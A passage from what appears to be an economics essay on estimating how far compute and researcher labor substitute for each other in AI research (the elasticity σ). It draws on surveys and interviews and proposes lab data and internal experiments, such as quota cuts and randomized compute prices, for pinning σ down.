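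Survey answers about changing one input cannot determine σ because the inputs' weights are also unknown. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who thought ten times the compute would make the program perhaps five times faster. With constant returns to scale, that estimate fits a σ of 0.5 if compute's weight is 0.89, a σ of 1 if it is 0.70, and a σ of 2 if it is 0.57.

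Gelles and colleagues also found that researchers who used the most compute were the most worried about not having enough. If all researchers shared a single CES function, those with more compute should value additional compute less than others with the same amount of labor. A likely explanation is that some kinds of research depend on compute more than others. If so, a survey of a whole lab would average over quite different values of γ and perhaps of σ.

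Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked about a change closer to full automation. In March 2024 interviews, five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labor, while compute continued to grow as before. They thought progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, and most saw the running time of experiments as the main constraint.

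If these answers describe research effort alone, they imply a σ between about 0.5 and 0.93 when compute and labor have equal weights, and between 0.64 and 1.15 when compute has a weight of two thirds. The conversion is rough because the interviewees were judging the overall pace of AI progress, which comes partly from larger training runs. Five people found through the interviewers' own contacts are also a weak basis for an estimate, but the size of the change makes their answers more informative about σ than answers about a doubling would be.

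### What labs could publish

Labs already hold records that would correct many of the errors in the existing estimates. The first four rows below come from Cunningham and colleagues' requests to AI companies, and the last row would go further than those requests.

| Data | Use in estimating σ |
|---|---|
| Yearly spending on researchers, experiments and research inference | Gives each input's weight and replaces the one-third rule |
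| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | Removes product staff and part of the differences in talent |
| Spending on experiments by research area over time | Helps show whether experiments need more compute as frontier models grow |
| A price index for the lab's own research inputs | Converts spending into quantities, which general price indexes do badly because compute gets cheaper while wages don't |
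| Each team's chips and staff, with the dates and reasons for changes | Provides natural experiments |

The first four would still describe only a few labs whose inputs grew together. Team records differ because one lab may have dozens of teams, and it sometimes changes their chip quotas for reasons unrelated to their prospects. For example, if a new data center opened three months late, the lab might have to cut every team's chips by a fifth.

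The lab could estimate the return to compute from the loss of output, and σ from how that loss differs across teams. If compute and labor are complements, teams with many researchers per chip should lose a larger percentage of their output than teams with few. If they are substitutes, those teams should lose a smaller percentage, and if σ is 1, the percentage should be the same for both. The comparison is weaker than a full experiment because the lab did not randomly assign the number of researchers per chip.

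Some quota changes would be unsuitable. For example, OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra models in August 2026 sharply cut the chips for those models but also stopped the researchers' work on them. A cut that follows a team's disappointing results would also be unsuitable, because the team's results would have been poor even without the cut. Labs would need to record why each quota changed, preferably before anyone knew how the change affected research.

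Varying internal prices could be more informative still. Suppose a lab gives each team a single budget for chips and staff, and charges a randomly chosen half of the teams twice as much for compute. Those teams will reduce their compute per researcher by 29% if σ is 0.5, by 50% if it is 1, and by 75% if it is 2. If the logarithm of compute per researcher has a standard deviation of 0.5 across teams, about 70 teams would be enough to distinguish a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1, compared with 2,450 when the lab doubles inputs and measures output.

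The price experiment needs so few teams because it relies on team leaders to know how well people can replace chips, rather than measuring research output. Unlike a survey, it gives them a real budget to spend. The leaders must also have time to hire or reassign people, or the estimate will be too low.
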